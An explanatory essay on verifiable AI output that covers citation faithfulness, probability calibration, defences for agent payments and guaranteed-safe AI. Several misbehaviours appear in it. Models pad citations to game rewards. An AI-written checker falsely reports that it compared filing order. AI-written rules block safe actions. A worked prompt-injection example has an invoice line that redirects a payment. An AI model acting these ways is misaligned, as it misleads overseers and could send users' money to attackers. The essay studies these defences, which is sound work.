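In January 2026 the defendants in a dispute over legal fees reported that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the lawyer had only removed quotation marks and had kept the false accounts of the cases. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they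 serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns using company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the court fined the lawyer, who had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, $2,500.

A program could have found the false quotations in the original brief, but it would have accepted the corrected version, because deleting the quotation marks removed the part of the claim it could test. A court that wanted machine-checkable citations would therefore have to require a quotation for every legal proposition. Someone would still have to judge whether the quotation supported the proposition, but could read a few lines instead of a whole decision.

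### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to produce it. A model might instead generate the answer from its training and then cite whichever passage seems to match best.

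Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations by planting words in its sources. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, a question and five passages. Asked who played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

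On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a set based on other web pages, it moved for 3%. The planted words must have caused these changes, because the passages were otherwise identical and the model always picks its most probable next token. The result shows that some citations follow matching words, though it doesn't directly show which passage the model had used for its first answer.

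Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts controlled whether it added a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence than they expected, which suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes.

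The researchers removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations by turning down the parts involved. Turning those parts up on harder questions that needed several documents raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Both studies used small models and mostly simple questions, and nobody has shown that the leading models of late 2026 choose citations in the same way.

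A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, just as a valid proof is enough however the solver found it. Whoever runs the system has more reason to care whether citations are faithful, meaning that they show which sources the system used. If a journal retracts a paper, a hospital may want to find every answer that relied on it. Unfaithful citations would make that list wrong, because it would include answers that cited the paper without using it and miss answers that used it without citing it.

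### Do rewards produce better citations or just more?

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. The agents' citations followed planted words about as often as the original model's did. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) says that rewarding only the answer does not penalize shortcuts and invented facts, and proposes rewarding the cited evidence as well.

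The details of such a reward matter a lot. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, starts with a part that a program can compute:

> R_fmt = (cited identifiers that exist) / (all cited identifiers)

An answer with no citations scores 0. A model could get full marks on this measure by attaching the same real passage to every claim, so a language model also judges each claim. For recall, it gives 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, ½ if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't support it at all. For precision, it gives 1 if those passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't.

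Suppose a search returns five passages, and an answer makes two claims that each need one of them. A model that cites only the needed passage after each claim scores 1 on everything. A model that cites all five passages after each claim also scores 1 for format, because all five exist, and 1 for recall, because the needed passage is among them. Since the judge rates the passages together, it may well rate them as relevant too. The reader would then have ten citations to check instead of two.

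*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls padding answers with citations "citation hacking" and has the judge deduct points for irrelevant citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalises responses with more than 3.5 citations per source. These penalties show that developers expect padding, but they don't measure how much of it occurs without them.

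Onweller and colleagues found that the providers whose models cited most tended to have less accurate citations. GPT-5 Mini wrote 1,272 cited statements, the most of any model, and only 39% passed the fact check. This suggests that rewarding a model for the number of its citations is a poor choice, though it doesn't show that doing so lowers their quality, because the models differ in many other ways. Rewarding citations that a judge finds support their claims is more promising, but the model may learn to exploit the judge, so a developer would need people to check a sample of the citations throughout training.

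### Claims with probabilities attached

A citation doesn't show how confident the reader should be in a claim. Some researchers want AI systems to write each claim as a separate statement, with its evidence and a probability that it is true.

The most ambitious proposal is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would also separate a fact from somebody's assertion of it. If somebody wrote on a web page that a drug is safe, the system would take as given only that they wrote it, and would estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The paper is a research plan and gives no measurements of how well such a system would work.

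In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI deliver every answer with evidence suited to the field, such as a proof in mathematics or a map of arguments in law. In their legal example, an AI system read 164 pages of briefs in a US Supreme Court case and produced a record of 40 arguments, with 52 links showing that one argument attacks another and 40 showing support. It then wrote a program to check the record, and the program confirmed that all 92 links connect arguments in the record. The system's output included a note that an expert still had to judge the legal accuracy.

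The program also reported that the arguments were consistent with the order in which the parties filed their briefs. But the code in the paper never compares any order. It looks up which brief each argument came from and reports success whatever it finds. The code includes a list of filing positions that it doesn't use, and the list wrongly puts the outside groups' brief before the respondent's, which was filed a week earlier. Anyone who accepts a checking program from the AI system being tested needs to read the program too.

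A claim can be wrong even if its record is perfectly formed. Here is the first claim about court cases again:

```
{
  "claim": "Court cases involving AI-invented citations
            fell by 75% during 2026",
  "probability": 0.95,
  "source": "ABA Journal, 23 November 2026",
  "quote": "only 117 in the fourth quarter"
}
```

Every field has the right kind of value, the source exists, and the quotation is exact. The probability is a number between 0 and 1, but the record doesn't show where it came from.

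Testers can only judge such probabilities over many claims. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be true. A common way to score this is the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

> Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A false claim costs 0.9025 at a probability of 0.95, but only 0.25 at 0.5. If the real chance that a claim is true is q, the expected score is:

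> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p = q. It therefore does best by stating the probability it actually assigns.

Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful. Suppose 70% of a system's claims are true and it gives every claim a probability of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell the true claims from the false ones, and its average score is 0.21. A second system gives 0.9 to half of its claims, of which 90% are true, and 0.5 to the rest, of which 50% are true. It is also calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but its average score is better, at 0.17, because its probabilities show which claims most need checking.

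A system that chooses its own claims can improve its average score by adding obvious ones, such as that November has 30 days. Testers can prevent this by choosing the questions themselves, as forecasting contests do. They also need to learn the answers eventually, or they can't score the system's probabilities. That is easy for next quarter's court cases, but they may never learn how many invented citations the courts failed to notice.

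## Can an agent's plan be checked before it acts?

A check on an AI agent's payments has to come before the agent acts, because a company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. If the agent states its plan in a typed form, a program can test where each input came from and whether each action stays within set limits. In tests, such checks have stopped nearly all attacks that used instructions hidden in documents. They also block some legitimate work, and they can't show whether a permitted plan is the one the user wanted.

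### One payment, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the €1,280 invoice, which belongs to order 417, with its approved limit of €1,300. The assistant submits this plan:

```
order   := get_order(417)
payee   := registered_account(order.supplier)
invoice := open_invoice(order)
amount  := read_total(invoice)
pay(payee, amount)
```

The company's checker labels every value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The employee's request, the purchasing records and the supplier register are trusted. The invoice came from outside, so it is untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for a value z computed from x and y:

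> label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. For this plan, the labels are:

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| order | purchasing records, using the number in the request | trusted |
| payee | supplier register, using the supplier in the order | trusted |
| invoice | the supplier's email | untrusted |
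| amount | the invoice | untrusted |

The company's policy for `pay` has two rules. The payee must be a trusted value from the supplier register. The amount may be untrusted, but it must not exceed the approved sum in the purchasing records. The checker can test the first rule before anything runs, because that rule depends only on how the plan obtains the payee. It needs the actual amount to test the second, so it holds the payment until the assistant has read the invoice. The invoice is for €1,280 and the approved sum is €1,300, so the payment goes through.

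Now suppose somebody has hidden a line in the invoice telling AI assistants that the supplier's bank details have changed, followed by a new account number. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An assistant that has read the line might propose a different payee:

```
payee := read_account(invoice)
```

This payee is untrusted, so the checker rejects the payment. It would also reject `registered_account(read_supplier(invoice))`, which takes the account from the register but uses the invoice to determine whose account it is. The checker doesn't need to recognise the hidden line as an attack. For the same reason, it would reject a genuine change of bank details until somebody had entered the new account in the register.

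Some bad plans still pass, because the labels show where a value came from but not whether it is the right one. If the assistant swaps two digits and writes `get_order(471)`, every label stays the same. As long as the invoice for order 471 is within that order's approved sum, the company pays a bill nobody asked it to pay. An invoice padded from €1,280 to €1,300 would pass too.

A checker can catch the swapped digits if it keeps its own copy of the request. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose this for device drivers, the programs that operate hardware. The untrusted driver can only propose actions, and a small trusted program carries them out. If the operating system asks for a write to disk block 100 and the driver proposes block 200, the trusted program compares the proposal with the request and rejects it, even though writing to either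 block is allowed. To do the same for payments, the company would need the request as a record with a field for the order number. The check still wouldn't catch the error if the employee had typed 471 in the request by mistake.

### Plans written as programs

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL as a system with two language models. The first turns the user's request into a program and never sees what the tools return. The second reads untrusted material, such as the invoice, but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the system checks every tool call against a policy for that tool.

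Fixing the sequence of steps in advance guarantees that nothing the agent reads can add, remove or reorder them. But a false account number can still pass through a correct plan. Each tool's policy has to prevent that, and Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on somebody writing every policy correctly and completely. A company using the agent must also trust the user, the planning model, the tools and the program that runs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs.

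Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, uses a simpler language with six kinds of step, so it can check the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the task and doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. The organisation that deploys SPA sets the labels and the policies.

SPA also keeps the labels on anything it stores. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The saved account number is still labeled untrusted, so the agent cannot use it as the payee.

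Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. None of the attacks succeeded, but turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version where one request builds on another, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

The main cause was that many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. If the company applied SPA's strict rule to every input of `pay`, the rule would block even the correct plan for order 417, because the amount comes from the invoice. The company could avoid this by allowing an untrusted amount up to a trusted limit, but somebody has to work out such an exception for each tool.

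Tools can be a source of attacks, since a planner reads their descriptions to decide which ones to use. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents a defence that plans in isolation to protect against poisoned descriptions. On AgentDojo, an agent with this defence used about 1.45 times as many tokens as one with no defence.

### Permission rules for tools

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, checks the values in a tool call and ignores where they came from. A simplified rule for the invoice might be:

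```
allow pay when payee == "ACCOUNT-58" and amount <= 1300
```

Progent blocks any tool call that its rules don't allow. It sits between the agent and its tools, so developers can add it without redesigning the agent.

The company can write permanent rules, such as one that forbids payments to any account outside the supplier register. A language model writes the other rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since hidden text could mislead that model, a logic solver compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when:

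> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy therefore cannot give the agent more permissions than the old one unless the change is approved. A cut in the limit from €1,300 to €1,280 takes effect automatically, but adding a second payee requires approval.

The guarantee holds only if the solver and the rule checker work correctly, and it is only as useful as the original rules and the approver's judgement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written rules as error-prone and notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks on an agent's text answers. Shi and colleagues also exclude harmful actions that the permissions allow, which would include paying the padded invoice.

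In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, every new permission was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

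### Actions that come with a proof

The example rule for Progent limits each payment separately, so it would let the agent pay the same invoice twice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), deals with totals by applying Necula's idea of proof-carrying code to single actions. The people involved first agree on a formal contract, which might cap total payments for order 417 at €1,300. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof in Lean that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and only then makes the call.

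For the first payment, the agent has to prove that 0 + 1,280 ≤ 1,300, which is easy. For a second payment, it would have to prove that 1,280 + 1,280 ≤ 1,300. That is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock doesn't pay.

The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. When a malicious email asks for the passport, the agent cannot prove that the recipient is the consulate, so it doesn't send anything. The agent also cannot book a poorly rated hotel, even if the hotel pays the agency a commission. A formula can't determine whether a hotel is good, so both parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and accept the model's rating as final.

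Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds for every possible agent, including a malicious one. The parties must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what the tools do. They must also write a contract that matches their intent. Describing a payment service formally is feasible, but describing everything that could cause physical harm is far harder.

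A bank might want evidence that a payment follows the company's policy without access to the company's records. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a way to provide it, and mentions invoice approval as a possible use. The parties write the policy as a logical formula, which software converts into an equation that holds only when the policy is satisfied. Let p be the account to be paid, r the registered account, a the amount to be paid and t the invoice total. The rule that p = r and a = t becomes:

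> (p − r)² + (a − t)² = 0

Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both squares are zero. If the agent enters €12,800 instead of €1,280, the second square is 11,520² and the check fails. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the equation holds, and the bank can check the proof without seeing the register or the invoice.

The certificate guarantees that the stated formula is true if the cryptography is secure. Gabbay notes that it doesn't show the formula is the right one. The bank would also need to be sure that r and t came from the real register and invoice, since a company could produce a valid certificate from false records.

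### Work that cannot be planned in advance

The main objection to checking whole plans is that people often give agents work whose steps nobody knows yet. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the agent cannot plan the work until it has read the email. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar problem, because they don't know what will appear after each click.

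*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much computer-use agents can plan in advance. The planner writes a program with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie banner that has to be closed first. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

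The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The planners dated from 2025, and Foerster and colleagues expect stronger ones to do better. Making a single plan used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent with no defence, and calling the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

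Rules for what such an agent may do are also hard to write. Hu and colleagues argue that a checker must be able to tell from a single action which operation it performs. A call to `pay` meets this condition, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or send money. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise finds that detailed tool rules suit these agents poorly, and notes that often the only person who could write the rules is a user with no security training. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent use a payment service's programming interface, where one exists, instead of the screen.

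One reply to the objection is to check each action just before it runs, so that the agent can still change its plan after every result, as it can under Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces which records contributed to each tool call and blocks any call that breaks a rule. After a block, the agent receives a message explaining which rule it broke and where it may get the data. For the invoice, the message might be "take the payee from the supplier register".

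A comparison of this system with nine others used the model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a harder version of AgentDojo. This system completed 61% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. CaMeL and Progent also stopped most attacks but completed far fewer tasks, so Progent's good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to tasks that change while the agent is working.

The explanatory messages substantially increased the number of tasks completed. With them, the system completed 6.5 percentage points more tasks than an agent with no defence. It completed 10.5 points fewer than that agent when it reported only that a policy had been violated, and 36.2 points fewer when it ended the task at the first violation. All three versions stopped almost all attacks.

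However, the zero is not a guarantee, because the system used a language model to look for hidden instructions, and a model can miss them. It needed this step because in AgentDyn the same document can contain both an attack and information the agent needs. Summers and colleagues also used only one type of attack on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rules from a few human-edited examples, and on AgentDojo some were so strict that they blocked safe actions.

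Developers can also let an agent replan freely within fixed limits. Progent does this by requiring approval to expand a policy's permissions but not to narrow them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which agents can write new tools for themselves and start other agents. Each permission is a token that a program needs before it can, for example, open a folder or use the network. Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that a new agent never starts with more permissions than the one that created it, and they list the assumptions behind each of their guarantees. For example, the guarantee that agents can undo edits to files depends on the storage system returning exactly what it saved.

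The remaining option is to ask a person about exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how researchers should measure the cost of a defence. Earlier studies compared protected agents, which had to finish without help, with unprotected ones that in practice would need a person to approve each important action. They propose a measure that counts the help:

> TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) / (all tasks)

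With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action completed 35.1% of tasks with no intervention. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the labels and policies into account when planning, and it completed 72.7% of tasks that way. Total interventions across all completed tasks fell from 52 to 7.3, averaged over repeated runs. These figures assume that people would approve every request needed for a legitimate task.

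Prudentia can ask a person to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can confirm once that the email is genuine, and the agent can then do all ten. To confirm a supplier's new bank details, an employee could phone the supplier once and update the register.

This planning costs more, though the amounts are small. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost about 0.4 cents for a simple agent with labels and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce Prudentia's cost.

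People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. L3M therefore lets agents act without asking if it can undo the action or if a permission already limits what the action can affect. Other actions go first to a reviewing model that has no tools and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. If there is no safer way, a person decides after seeing a description of the action's effect instead of the command.

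## Could AI be required to prove that its proposals are safe in the physical world?

Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts can stop an agent from overspending because people can describe a payment service formally. Some researchers want to extend this kind of check to laboratories, drones and factories, so that nobody could carry out an AI system's risky proposal without a machine-checked proof that it is safe. But such a proof applies to a formal description of the world, and nobody has an adequate description of the human body or of society. It is much easier to prove that a proposal follows a narrower rule, such as a list of sequences that a DNA machine may make. By late 2026 the main programme set up to test the wider idea had turned mostly to software.

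### No proof, no action

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the strongest version of the requirement. It describes an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release the virus from drones. Under the proposal, the design software would output a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would need safety proofs before they could operate, and data centres would run only certified programs.

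Tamper-resistant hardware would check each proof before allowing the action. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy experts before it can sell a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the standard automatically.

They argue that people could rely on these proofs whatever the aims of the AI that wrote them. Even a superintelligent system that wanted to deceive people could not prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is easy. One checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, has only 300 lines of Python. AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specification. This is Necula's argument for proof-carrying code, applied to a far more capable author. The argument depends on the checker being sound, and the false Collatz proof showed that even a widely used checker can have a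 serious bug.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This inference works for a machine with a finite number of states and exactly known rules. For a laboratory, the axioms may allow situations that could never happen, so a missing proof might only mean that the axioms leave out a fact about biology.

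### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined a larger group that set out a broader approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems whose safety guarantee comes from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
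- A verifier establishes, with a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model proven to be consistent with the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would cover everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues consider ordinary testing too weak for the verifier, but they accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

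They also give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then:

> P(the system stays safe in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The proof is correct in both cases, but small doubts about the model add up with each step. ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, because it can't be derived from the proof.

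### What would "harmless" mean for a DNA machine?

A DNA synthesis machine receives a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and makes the corresponding molecule. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. In simplified form, the requirement is:

> For every sequence s that the machine makes: P(s leads to serious harm) ≤ b

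To prove this, people would first have to define "leads to" in a way that covers what somebody might do with the molecule later, such as putting it into a virus or a human cell. They would also have to decide whether "serious harm" includes a week of fever, a cancer that appears 20 years later, or the side effects of a treatment for a fatal disease.

Calculating the probability requires a model of how any possible sequence could affect any human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect understanding of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

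Someone must also choose b. If b is one in a million and machines make ten million different sequences a year, the rule allows up to ten harmful ones a year on average. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation.

A list of banned sequences avoids nearly all of these problems:

> For every sequence s that the machine makes and every banned sequence t: s does not contain t

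This rule is only about text, so developers could prove that the machine's control program obeys it, much as they already prove properties of other software. Dalrymple and colleagues consider machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens one of the easier early goals. If the list contained GATTACA, the machine would not make CCGATTACAGG, but it would make CCGATTACTGG, which differs by one letter, even if the two molecules had the same effect. The proof also would not protect against a new pathogen that nobody had listed, and AI might help people design one.

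A list of approved sequences would block new pathogens too. Omohundro explained in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that he and Tegmark had assumed such a list. A biosafety board would decide which sequences were safe, and the proof would show only that a rogue AI could not make any others. This is far more practical than their paper's phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests. But scientists could not make a new sequence until the board approved it, and if the board approved a dangerous one by mistake, the machine would make it.

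Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a rule that would need no list. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone. A program could model how each protein encoded in the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence unless it could show that none of these interactions would let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. The check would miss sequences that cause harm without infection, such as a gene for a toxin. Ammann admits that the wider defence system she would base on this check is too hard to build with current technology.

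### Objections to the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay Ammann quotes and answers, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

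Dickson also argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction would require this, such as how many times a patient will cough. A safety proof can use a model that is vague about details, as long as the real outcome always lies within the range it predicts. She is right, but the range must also be narrow enough to be useful. A model in which any sequence could have any effect would never be wrong, but it would lead the machine to reject everything.

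*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a similar objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and declined an offer to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Proving that DNA is safe for humans would, he says, take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", given how much of human biology is still unknown.

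In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds adds that safety depends on the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine. He challenges readers to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking the legitimate research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. The same experiment could be valuable or dangerous depending on who does it and what they do with the results, so specifying only the equipment would not be enough.

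Ammann largely accepts the objection as it applies to human behaviour. She doesn't think the approach suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because people can use language in too many ways for anyone to specify safety formally. She considers it more suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand much better.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build formally verified software, and regards formal verification as one useful method among several. But he doesn't think verified tools can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than hand-specified software at many tasks, and points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

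### Starting with rules that already exist

A regulator could begin with safety rules that people already follow and put them in a form that a program can check. Suppose a laboratory requires that the two doors of its airlock are never open together. The specification takes one line:

> At every moment: not (inner door open and outer door open)

A developer could prove that the door controller always obeys this rule as long as the sensors and locks work. Engineers can test the sensors and locks, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors in case someone has tampered with one. The proof doesn't show that closed doors keep a pathogen inside, but the laboratory already assumes they do. With Omohundro's list of approved sequences, too, experts make the safety judgement and the machine enforces it.

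For systems that engineers understand well, a regulator could ask for proof of a limit on risk instead of proof that nothing will go wrong. Ammann's example is a proof that part of a system has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C during operation. A monitor would compare the running system's behaviour with the world model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller would take over if they diverged.

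In reply, Hatfield-Dodds agreed that monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor can show when the model is wrong. However, the backup is useful only if there is still time to recover, so it may be able to return a power grid to a safe state but cannot bring back a virus that has left the laboratory.

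Engineers can often make a simplified model that works well without being able to prove how accurate it is. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the bat's soft rubber, which the simulation represented with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to play against people, but its error had no certified limit. A regulator who required a proven bound would also need that limit.

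In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) suggests having people judge the statement and a program check the proof, as in machine-checked mathematics. This suits the airlock example, because people can read the whole rule and test its assumptions. To accept a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, they would also have to judge a model of human biology, which might be far harder to check than the proof.

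### What the UK's programme had shown by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop and test these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would verify a powerful AI system's proposals before they took effect. Possible uses include energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine UK teams would develop methods for providing quantitative safety guarantees.

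The programme then changed direction. ARIA dropped plans for a dedicated team to develop specialised AI because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In 2026 ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. It concluded that the programme had been wrong to assume that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), written after she became director, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

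The change left the original claim largely untested, though these reasons don't show that safety proofs for physical systems are impossible. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page described no completed safety proof for a physical system. Physical projects that already had funding were continuing. A team working on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and was working with companies to build and test them.

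ARIA's eight newest projects share £22 million and aim to produce proofs about widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann promised in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), the scheme's call for applications, that an independent team would attack the results every eight weeks. She also acknowledged that getting the specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

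Her best precedent is HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. This is strong evidence that proofs can protect the software inside a physical machine, but as with the Mars lander, they don't guarantee that the machine itself won't fail.

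Tegmark's own project is also about software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

A mechanical device would be a more direct test of physical proofs. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a lock and proving that nobody could pick it. The proof would require a formal model of the lock's moving parts and of the ways to attack it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a great proposal and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. A lock is far simpler than a human cell, and its designers can choose every part.

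## What have laws requiring machine-readable reports achieved?

The longest record of a law requiring machine-readable reports comes from company accounts. Since 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has made listed companies label the figures in their accounts so that programs can read them. The cost of doing this has fallen, and the labels seem to help the SEC review accounts. But many wrong figures passed automatic checks, and at first the rule may have helped large investors at the expense of small ones.

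Some AI laws now use the phrase "machine-readable" too, mostly for marks showing that a text or picture came from an AI system. These marks don't show whether the content is right.

### How a company tags one figure

The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) required companies to file their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) and post them on their websites in the same format. Parker Poe's *Public Companies Required to Use Interactive Data* (2009), a law firm's guide to the rule, compares XBRL's tags to electronic bar codes because each tag labels a single item.

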